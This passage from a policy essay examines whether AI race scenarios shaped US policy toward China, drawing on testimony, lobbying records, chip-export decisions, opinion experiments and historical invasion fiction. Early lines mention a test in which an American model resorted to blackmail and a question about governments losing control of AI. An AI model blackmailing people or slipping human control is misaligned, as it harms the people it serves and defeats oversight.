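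In his testimony, Clark described the blackmail test and said that Americans could manage such problems at home but "can't manage this in China". That made a fault found in an American model sound like a Chinese danger. Kuiken had also turned to China when Axios asked him about control, as had Vance in Rome. Vance and Clark had both read *AI 2027*, in which fear of China leads people to dismiss a warning about their own AI, yet they still turned a question about control into one about China. This suggests that a more frightening story about losing control may not be enough to slow the race.

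Tokuda's question fits this habit least. She called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether any country, "including our own", might lose control of its AI and create an independent power that the whole world would have to deal with. Her five minutes had run out, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

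## Who spread the race narrative, and whether the scenarios made a difference

The race language that members of Congress used in June 2025 was about eight years old. Companies had used it to win defence contracts, fight regulation and argue about trade with China, sometimes on opposite sides. To judge what Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo added, it helps to look first at everything else that was spreading the race narrative.

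### The race story before the scenarios

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the American technology industry used the story of a race with China between 2017 and 2025. It compares what companies and their allies told officials and the public, in testimony, policy submissions, white papers and advertisements, with what the government did. The four find that the companies and their allies used the story to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu, a journalist, sets out much of the material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

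In 2017, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest to the space race. As early as that year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Altman's claim, made seven years before Aschenbrenner's essay, is closer to Merton's false rumour than anything in the scenarios is, because it was a specific statement about what China was already doing.

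Mark Zuckerberg used the same argument against regulation in 2018, when he testified to senators about the misuse of Facebook users' data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He warned them that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In August 2026 he was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

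Defence companies used the race narrative to sell to the Pentagon. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that an American sprint for superintelligence would provoke an attack.

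Eric Schmidt, who also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021 that China's progress should concern all Americans. The commission wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. So two of the three people who wrote the paper had spent years spreading the race narrative before they warned where it could lead.

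In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Liu reports that several of the officials responsible had passed through the same few institutions, including the commission and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. The analyst Paul Triolo gives a similar history in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, tracing the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that whoever wants to control AI should control the hardware it needs. The idea came from researchers worried about dangerous AI in anyone's hands. By 2022, its advocates in Washington were applying it mainly to China, which fits the shift Sears describes from a threat to humanity to a threat to the nation.

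Two episodes from 2024 and 2025 show that the race argument had become routine. California's SB 1047 would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, although his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models.

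In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including faster construction of data centres and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes its warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan has the same target year, which is three years after the date Aschenbrenner had made famous.

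Liu's history shows that companies made the argument constantly, but it gives weaker evidence that the argument worked. Companies gave other reasons too, and a collection of cases in which they mentioned China leaves out those in which they got their way without mentioning it. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Yet in 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said that America would lose the race without it, and Congress rejected the ban.

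Liu also discloses a conflict of interest. The main funder of Transformer, which published the article, is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and RAND. The article names both among the organisations that shaped Biden's policy, so the connection does not seem to have protected them.

### Lobbying, rivalry and DeepSeek

Company lobbying explains some hawkish policies well, such as resistance to regulation. Most of the large developers wanted protection from state laws and could all use the same argument for it. Lobbying is a poor explanation for the 2022 chip controls, which cost Nvidia, AMD and Intel sales in a large market.

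Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry with earlier interest groups that had privileged access to information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is most apt on access to information, because officials who want to know how close AGI is have to ask the companies building it.

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

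The older rivalry explains why officials of both parties found the argument believable. He and Heeks trace the narrative mainly to officials and commentators, and Americans who distrusted China over Taiwan or trade were suspicious without any company's prompting. But the rivalry changed little between 2024 and 2025, while American policy on chips and safety rules changed a great deal, so something else must account for the policy change.

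DeepSeek's R1 model, the obvious candidate for a cause, came out too late to have caused either Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI safety or the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Chinese company released R1, which came surprisingly close to the best American models despite the chip controls, on 20 January 2025. Trump took office and revoked the order that same day, and the commission had approved its call two months earlier. David Sacks, then the White House adviser in charge of AI, said afterwards that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke the order, since it had "hamstrung" American companies.

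Most people saw R1 as confirming what they already believed. Sacks saw a reason to deregulate. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which favours chip controls, thought the controls were worth keeping because DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Triolo thought R1 showed how hard it was to hold Chinese companies back. DeepSeek may have had more influence in April 2025, when the administration banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules. But the administration relented within months.

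*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the argument that the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. If that is right, OpenAI and its rivals would hurry even if China did nothing, and citing the Chinese threat would mainly help them avoid being slowed down. It would also explain why companies asked for such different things in the name of the same race. The US–China rivalry made the race argument credible, and whoever had influence with the administration decided which policies it was used to justify.

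### Selling chips to the rival

The reversal on chips is the best evidence that "winning the race" does not commit a government to any particular policy.

| | Biden administration | Second Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Restricted from October 2022, then tightened repeatedly | H20 banned in April 2025; H20 and the more powerful H200 later allowed |
| Safety rules at home | Executive order on AI safety in 2023 | Order revoked on the first day; state laws discouraged |
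| What winning meant | Reaching AGI before China | Having the world use American chips and software |

Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's officials said privately that they had planned every move to stop China from getting to advanced AI first. Liu writes that three ideas had become popular among them after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who believed all three would have a strong reason not to sell a rival the hardware to build AGI.

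Trump's advisers were divided about whether AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, thought that talk of AGI arriving soon had done harm and that events had all but refuted it. If AGI is not close, the US risks much less by selling chips to China. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025) explains the shift toward sales partly by commercial interest, because export controls had limited American companies' profits and led them to look for customers abroad.

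The administration tightened some chip restrictions and loosened others. In May 2025 it extended a ban on Huawei's Ascend AI chips to the whole world, and Trump signed chip deals in the Middle East (UTS, 2025). That month it also withdrew a Biden-era rule designed to stop Chinese companies from getting American chips through other countries, but promised a replacement. By January 2026 it had allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, the decision that Pottinger attacked before the House.

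Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture. They are right if the race is to superintelligence, and in that sense the loosening counts against the charge that scenarios have set Washington racing. It is weaker evidence about the race narrative's influence, because officials also used the race to justify the sales.

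The H200 sales to China are also hard to reconcile with a strong influence from *AI 2027*, in which a shortage of chips keeps China behind. An official persuaded by the scenario would have blocked the sales, but the administration allowed them even though Vance had read it.

Chip controls have the clearest connection to war of any policy the race story has helped to justify. Triolo worries that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. By May 2025, China had already responded to the controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Loosening the controls by selling China chips removes some of the motive to act against Taiwan and some of the grievance, which could make war less likely. But it also narrows the American lead, and Aschenbrenner feared that a narrow lead would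 leave no time for safety, so it could make a reckless race more likely.

### The argument against rules

The pressure against regulation is a separate effect, although critics often treat it as part of the same problem. It can grow even while relations with China improve, because companies don't need a conflict over Taiwan to seek relief from state laws. The danger it creates comes mainly from unsafe AI.

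Abiri, a law professor, calls the argument for putting speed ahead of regulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to this argument, the national security benefit of each month gained outweighs any risk that oversight would reduce, so a country should win first and fix problems later. In its proposals, for example, OpenAI complained about the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year, and offered voluntary cooperation on security in exchange for relief from them. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and avoid "European-style regulations". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes the outcome as a "total reversal" in the federal government's position.

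Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and asks whether deregulation delivers it. Abiri rejects three assumptions behind the claim that it does, which are that deregulation would produce a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that the extra speed would make the country safer overall. On the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, Abiri cites a study of financial technology companies that raised about 15% more money after joining a regulatory sandbox. On the third, Abiri expects weaker oversight to help propagandists and hackers soon, makers of biological weapons later, and eventually an AI that nobody can control.

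The evidence that the second assumption fails is thin, because a sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. The point about the lead is stronger, but it doesn't settle the matter for someone who expects an intelligence explosion. A 2% gap between chatbots is little guide to what a lead of a few months would be worth once AI did the research. If Chinese models catch up within a year, the case for international rules also becomes stronger than the case for national ones, because American safety rules will not stop someone from using a Chinese model to design a pathogen.

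Aschenbrenner's plan only partly fits the Regulation Sacrifice. He would get ahead first and deal with safety from a position of strength, but he also wants strict security at the laboratories and a government project, and OpenAI's proposals ask for neither. *AI 2027* fits even less well, because its race ending is about a company that dismisses a safety warning. Abiri cites it to support the claim that deregulation in a race would remove the means of keeping powerful AI under human control.

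Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a related argument about the armed forces in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power, and who devised some of the first methods for deciding how much risk from a technology the public should accept. For nuclear power he proposed a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year for every million people. He thought that in a democracy engineers should measure the risk and let others decide what was tolerable. He worked during an arms race with the Soviet Union, which is a good reason to doubt that racing forces a country to abandon its standards.

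Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable, and that the companies justify this by citing a supposed arms race with China. Part of their evidence is that AI companies use the term "safety case" differently from engineers. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use. AI companies have applied the term to arguments about general-purpose models, which have no one particular use.

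A military buyer who hears the familiar words may think a chatbot has passed the kind of tests an aircraft would. One cited example is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate such models. The Pentagon replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", although the navy's chief information officer had warned against using commercial models in operations.

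The "self-fulfilling prophecy" in their subtitle differs from the one that race scenarios are accused of creating. In theirs, Americans fear that China will overtake them, so they put unreliable AI into weapons and infrastructure, adversaries exploit its faults, and the country ends up weaker. This can happen even if China does not respond.

They also hold AI safety organisations partly responsible, along with the companies, for letting speculative dangers and an arms race replace ordinary engineering standards. *AI 2027* discusses both, so the criticism would apply to it too. As with the essayists, the argument is weakest on causation. Officials in a hurry to use a new technology have lowered standards before without being influenced by a theory of superintelligence. Some of the doubts about what AI can do also look less justified now than they did in April 2025.

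### What was left for the scenarios to add

The scenarios came too late to have started the race narrative, and most of their ideas were already circulating. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned Congress of grave threats to national security within two to three years. He also said that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. OpenBrain's leaders make that argument in *AI 2027*, and Vance made the same argument to Douthat.

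The idea of a decisive strategic advantage is older still. Triolo credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was discussing whether companies should develop AI openly or in secret, not rivalry between great powers. Washington think tanks and officials applied it to China. When Aschenbrenner published, the chip controls were already 20 months old and Biden had seven months left in office. *AI 2027* appeared after Biden left office.

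In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". In October 2024, four months after *Situational Awareness*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies should scale up quickly, deny its rivals chips, and then offer them the benefits of AI if they gave up competing. This is close to the plan in Aschenbrenner's essay, but Amodei said he got the strategy from a RAND draft. Without that acknowledgement, the similarity and timing could easily have suggested that the essay influenced him, when it may not have.

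Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo did contribute a connected story. Officials already had a deadline, a warning about China and a theory of dominance, each from a different source. *Situational Awareness* combined them into an argument that an outsider could follow, and *AI 2027* gave them dates, characters and consequences. This could have made the race to superintelligence easier to imagine for people who knew only the race for market share. Triolo, who blames advocates of chip controls for what he calls a self-fulfilling prophecy, uses *AI 2027* to illustrate where those controls could lead, but does not list it among the causes.

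The essay's most visible effect may have been on investors. Shortly after publishing it, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres to reach AGI. But the money goes to industries that must grow for his forecast to come true, and he expected their growth to finally make the Chinese Communist Party take AGI seriously.

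## Surveys and experiments on what race messages do to opinion

Testimony and lobbying records show who repeated the race narrative, but not whether hearing it changes anyone's mind. Researchers have run only a few randomized experiments on that question, and the one most relevant to the charge against race scenarios is almost eight years old.

### The 2019 arms race experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included the experiment in a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Governance of AI program (GovAI), then at Oxford University. Their January 2019 report gives the results in its chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, and GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* gives the wording.

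Zhang and Dafoe first had all participants read that the United States and China were investing billions in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command, and that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning. They then randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 500. The control group read nothing more.

The nationalist group read that some leaders in the American military and technology industry wanted the government to work with technology companies, particularly on military systems, and to spend much more on AI research to stay ahead of China. The message then quoted a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official wrote that China's AI effort, a "21st Century Manhattan Project", had put it on a path to "getting there first".

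The war-risks group read that some prominent thinkers feared "extreme dangers" from the race. Both countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not fully understand or could not control. This could cause catastrophic accidents, such as a "rapid, automated escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons". The message ended with Elon Musk's warning that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of World War Three".

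The common humanity group read the same warning about accidents, followed by a statement from Stephen Hawking instead of one from Musk. Hawking had said that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" unless people learned to avoid its risks, but that researchers could also "create AI for the good of the world".

All four groups then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep from falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, such as on common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of the race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

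| Message after the shared opening | People | More military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

Only the war-risks message had a statistically significant effect, and it reduced support for military spending. The nationalist message, which is the closest of the three to what critics fear from race scenarios, had no detectable effect on either question.

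GovAI describes the war-risks effect as a 27% fall in agreement, but the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. The 27% matches the fall in the average score, where answers run from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. If "don't know" counts as the overall average, the score was 0.613 in the control group and 0.446 in the war-risks group. The percentage looks large because the starting score was close to zero, and the same drop from 1.5 would have been 11%. Anyone can rerun the analysis with the public data and code that Zhang and Dafoe (2019) point to in *Methodology*.

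Even this modest result is open to doubt. The common humanity group read the same paragraph about runaway military AI, and its support for spending did not fall. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning. The result could also be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe compared three messages with the control group on two questions, and six independent tests would produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time even if no message had any effect.

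The lack of a nationalist effect is also weak evidence. With 500 people in each group, an experiment will usually miss a shift of three or four percentage points in the share who agree. The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compares different lessons that people might draw from the race. It cannot show how hearing about a race affects someone who has not heard of one.

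Many respondents had probably heard of a US–China arms race anyway. According to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, the average respondent put the chance of such a race affecting large numbers of Americans at 60%, and the chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values at 48%. The second figure is below the two-thirds trust needed for restraint in the first game theory example, though the survey question was about cooperation in general, not whether China would stop racing.

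Support for more military AI and support for cooperation with China were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. In the war-risks group the correlation was −0.12, so those people were a little more inclined to see the two policies as alternatives.

The study predates the American chip controls and ChatGPT by nearly four years, and all three texts that critics now blame came after those. It concerned military AI and did not mention superintelligence, and each of its messages was two short paragraphs long. It is now most useful as a design to repeat.

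### When another country builds the weapons first

Support for arming rises in experiments that tell people what a rival already has. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave randomly chosen people different reasons for building autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. He reported in the international politics blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In a later lecture, covered in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* in The Colgate Maroon-News, he said that people's moral qualms disappeared when they heard that America's adversaries were already developing and deploying the weapons.

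Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found most Americans opposed to autonomous weapons, criticised Horowitz's method in Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016) because some of his conditions asked people to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Her objection matters less here, because a race scenario also asks readers to assume things about a rival, and the question is what they would support on that assumption.

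Gallup found a similar pattern in a larger and more recent survey of 3,128 American adults, conducted between 25 April and 5 May 2025. In Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Strong support doubled to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The Axios headline names China, but Gallup's question was about other countries in general.

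This was not a randomized experiment. Gallup seems to have asked the same people both questions in turn, and people who have just said no can tell that a follow-up beginning "but what if" is meant to make them reconsider. A fairer test would ask a random half of the sample only the second question. Horowitz's results suggest that some of the 14-point rise would remain in such a test, but they don't show how much.

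Who the enemy is may matter less than what it has built. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, summarises a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent made no significant difference to support for using the weapons. If that holds for AI in general, *AI 2027* might alarm readers more by describing the theft of a model than by naming China as the thief.

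Some polls include a race message but have no way to measure its effect. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model appeared, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) told 2,076 registered voters that China's latest models were on a par with American ones, then asked for their view. 47% chose the answer that China's progress threatened national security, 30% chose the threat to the economy and jobs, and 23% were not concerned. Every respondent heard the parity claim before answering, so the poll can't separate existing alarm from alarm that the question created.

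### Why Americans want to lead

In a RAND survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). The same share gave at least a 6 when asked separately how concerned they would be if China led.

People who knew more about AI applications such as ChatGPT cared more about American leadership, even after RAND allowed for age, sex and education. They were not significantly more worried about China leading. RAND's explanation is that familiarity makes people want the technology's benefits, while worry about China comes from their general view of the country. If so, a scenario that teaches readers about AI might add little to the fear of China that most of them already have. But this is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who care about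 national leadership in technology follow AI more closely. Using a chatbot is also very different from reading a story about China stealing AI technology.

The public's view of the race also differs from the scenarios. The United States is ahead in both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called the two equal, and a third were not sure. Five months earlier, Pottinger had told Congress that the American lead was large and growing.

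Americans could come to believe that China was ahead in AI without a race scenario. In the 2019 GovAI report, 53% rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46% said the same of American research. GovAI partly attributed this to news coverage of China catching up and warned that exaggerating Chinese capability could worsen tensions. The belief that China is ahead is closer to Merton's false rumour than anything in the scenarios is, and the scenarios could even correct it.

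In the Pew survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. Among Republicans, 54% said it was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The share was 56% among people over 65 and 26% among those under 30. Because opinion differs this much by party and age, the average effect of a race message could hide opposite effects in different groups.

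### Safety rules against keeping the lead

Some polls ask people to choose between leading in AI and being careful, and most choose to be careful. In a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). More Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it, although they were less keen than Democrats. A Change Research poll in March 2025 had found majorities both for stricter rules and for slowing China's AI development.

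Gallup's 2025 survey, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found the same combination. In it, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80% wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred faster development even if that meant reducing the rules. Gallup did not explicitly present slower development as losing to China, so the Change Research question is the harder test of support for rules. A poll reported in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, came from a coalition of artists campaigning for limits on AI.

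These are plain polls, so they show what people prefer but not what would persuade them. They do make it less likely that race scenarios pushed Washington into deregulation by winning over the public, because they found no majority for giving up safety rules to beat China. Companies and officials constantly argued for doing so in 2025, and the administration acted on much of that argument without most voters agreeing. Any influence the scenarios had on regulation more likely came through officials and their advisers.

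### Fear of a rival and fear of the race

People seem to want arms when they hear that a rival has them, and may want fewer when they hear that the race could end in catastrophe. The same person can respond to both messages. In the game theory models, a rival's weapons make it worse to be the only side holding back, while a warning about accidents makes racing less attractive.

In Gallup's survey, most people didn't support building autonomous weapons, but did if other countries had built them first. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning them, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. The surveys had different respondents, and a treaty is easier to support when the question includes enforcement. Still, the public seems to prefer that nobody have the weapons, but does not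 want its own side to be the only one without them. These preferences fit an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma.

A warning about AI can also backfire. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries that included the United States, China, Taiwan and Germany. They asked how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, ranging from finding supply routes in satellite images to destroying enemy units with no human involved. The last of these was the least popular in every country.

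Hawkish people, such as those who thought war was sometimes necessary to protect their country's interests, were more supportive of military AI. Believing that AI would benefit society predicted support even more strongly. People who saw greater risks in AI, including loss of control and threats to humanity's existence, were also more supportive, contrary to what Jungherr and his colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology as one their own country must have.

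The survey was preregistered, which guards against selective reporting, but it did not randomly assign people's fears, and anxious people may worry about both AI and foreign enemies. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that readers frightened by the race ending of *AI 2027* will want to slow down. Congressman Dusty Johnson had the opposite reaction to a warning about superintelligence, concluding that "we have got to win".

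The GovAI war-risks message described AI as dangerous and explained that racing would lead people to deploy systems they could not control. The general questions about risk in the nine-country survey did not make that link. A scenario that shows the race causing the disaster may therefore discourage racing better than one that shows a frightening AI and leaves readers to decide who should have it. The two studies differ too much in date and method to prove this.

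### Testing a whole scenario

No published study appears to have given a full race scenario to a random group and measured its effect on their views of China, and none seems to have tested race messages on officials. The closest experiment is in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which gave AI experts one of four short readings at random. One came from *Situational Awareness*, and another was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

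None of the readings produced a statistically significant change. The experts responded similarly to Aschenbrenner's excerpt and the *Wired* article, and most favourably to an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. But only 87 of the 111 experts got past the reading stage, about 22 per text, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. Field measured nine beliefs about whether AGI was near, dangerous and controllable, and none about China, weapons or cooperation.

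Stories might affect how near a danger feels more than what people want done about it. In two preregistered experiments reported in *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI to imagine themselves in a scenario about a distant policy risk. This made the risk feel closer than an expert-written account did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Its effect on policy attitudes was less consistent. Kokotajlo's team chose a story partly because it would feel more real, and these results are some evidence that a story can do that without changing its readers' politics.

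A better test would use the scenarios themselves, with one altered version to isolate the part that critics object to.

| Group reads | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | The effect of the scenario and its warning |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Whether an American victory teaches a different lesson |
| Race ending with an American company in place of China's | How much of the effect depends on China |
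| Aschenbrenner's chapter on China | The effect of open advocacy for an American lead |
| An unrelated story of the same length | The baseline |

Afterwards, participants would estimate how likely China is to hold back if the United States does, and how likely a race is to end in disaster even for the winner. *AI 2027* could both lower trust in China and make racing look deadlier, and a single question about support for racing could not separate the two effects. Because people readily agree to both arming and cooperation, the researchers should also make them choose between packages of policies, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did with rules for AI in seven countries. A last question could come from a LessWrong post, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, in which advisers report that a Chinese AI is rapidly improving itself and unanimously recommend a military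 strike.

Detecting a five-point shift reliably would take nearly 1,600 people per group. Researchers would also need to survey the same people again a month later, since an opinion that lasts only until the end of the questionnaire won't influence policy. A study of the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After* has the same problem.

Officials are harder to recruit, but Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, describes a survey of policymakers, military planners and technical experts about when AI might escape control and how likely that is. Half of a similar group could read the race ending and the other half the unrelated story. With 150 people in each half, the experiment could reliably detect only a shift of about 16 points or more, and the researchers would have to exclude anyone who, like Vance, had already read the scenario.

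If *AI 2027* made officials trust China less and want a pause less, the critics would be right about the first step of their argument. If it made them trust China less but want a verified pause more, because racing now looked deadlier, the defenders would have the better case. The version without China would show whether the warning works without a foreign rival.

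## Earlier war scenarios and what they did to policy

Nobody has tested how a race scenario affects officials, but historians know what governments did after earlier war scenarios became famous. Writers have credited stories about a German invasion with giving Britain its secret services, forecasts of a Soviet missile lead with starting an American build-up, and a television film about nuclear war with turning Ronald Reagan towards peace. In each case, part of the change had begun before the scenario appeared.

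### The invasion of Britain

In May 1871, as Germany was completing its victory over France, *Blackwood's Magazine* anonymously published *The Battle of Dorking*, a story by the army engineer George Chesney. The narrator, a former volunteer soldier, recalls how a country that is obviously Germany destroyed the Royal Navy with secret weapons, landed an army and won a battle in Surrey, after which Britain lost its empire. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Battle of Dorking* describes the story as a warning against complacency and probably the most influential of the early tales of future war.

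*The Battle of Dorking* influenced other writers. *1871, Reactions to The Battle of Dorking* lists sequels, satires, a version from the German side and explanations of why the invasion could not have happened, most of them from 1871. William Gladstone, the prime minister, complained in a speech that September that such alarm made Britain look ridiculous abroad and would cost taxpayers money. Critics of AI race scenarios now make similar complaints about their effects on foreign readers and military spending.

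The influence of Chesney's story on the government is harder to establish. *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain* (Kirkwood, 2012) follows its effect on political debate through the 1870s and beyond. But the war secretary, Edward Cardwell, had introduced the main army reform of the time, a bill to end the sale of officers' commissions, in February 1871, before the story appeared. Keeling, in a thesis on British liberal internationalism, argues that the country's vulnerability was largely a myth created by alarmists in the armed forces. Chesney was an officer, so his story may have been a product of that alarm as much as a cause of it.

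William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910* more plausibly changed something. The *Daily Mail* serialised it from March to July 1906, and Lord Roberts, a retired field marshal campaigning for compulsory military training, wrote a letter commending it. In the novel, the British eventually drive the Germans out, but the war ruins them, and Le Queux ends by blaming the nation for ignoring a warning. Shimmin, in *William Le Queux and British Spying*, puts sales at over a million copies. A pirated German translation with a different ending also appeared in 1906.

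In *Spies of the Kaiser* (Le Queux, 1909), more than 5,000 German agents are already at work in Britain. That year James Edmonds, an army intelligence officer, was collecting evidence of German spying for the government, and Le Queux gave him volumes of names and addresses. According to Murder & Mayhem's *A Secret Service*, a popular account, the volumes were little more than lists of ordinary German immigrants, but Edmonds accepted them without question. The government then set up the Secret Service Bureau, whose home and foreign sections became MI5 and MI6.

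A novelist's false claims went into an official inquiry, which led to a new bureau. No one has shown a path this direct from fiction to policy for a race scenario. But Cambridge University Library's *Spy Fever* attributes the bureau both to official belief in a large spy network and to British ignorance of German plans, which was real. Edmonds also already wanted a counter-espionage service, and Le Queux gave him material for his case.

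The rivalry with Germany predated Le Queux's serial. Germany had passed laws to expand its navy in 1898 and 1900, and Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* a month before the serial began. He was also one writer among many. *In Service of Empire*, an article in a CIA journal, conservatively estimates that publishers put out 300 spy novels between 1901 and 1914, and nobody can separate the effect of his novels from that of the others.

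When war came in 1914, a publisher reissued Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* with a preface that invited readers to recognise their own situation in it. Merton warned about this kind of apparent confirmation. Chesney could have been right about Germany, but four decades of such stories could also have made Britain and Germany more hostile. The war did not follow his plot, because Germany invaded Belgium and France but never England.

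### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. (Commentators compared DeepSeek's R1 to Sputnik in 2025.) American intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Their forecasts appear in a 1968 study by Howard Stoertz of the CIA, included in the agency's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

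| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | Date it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
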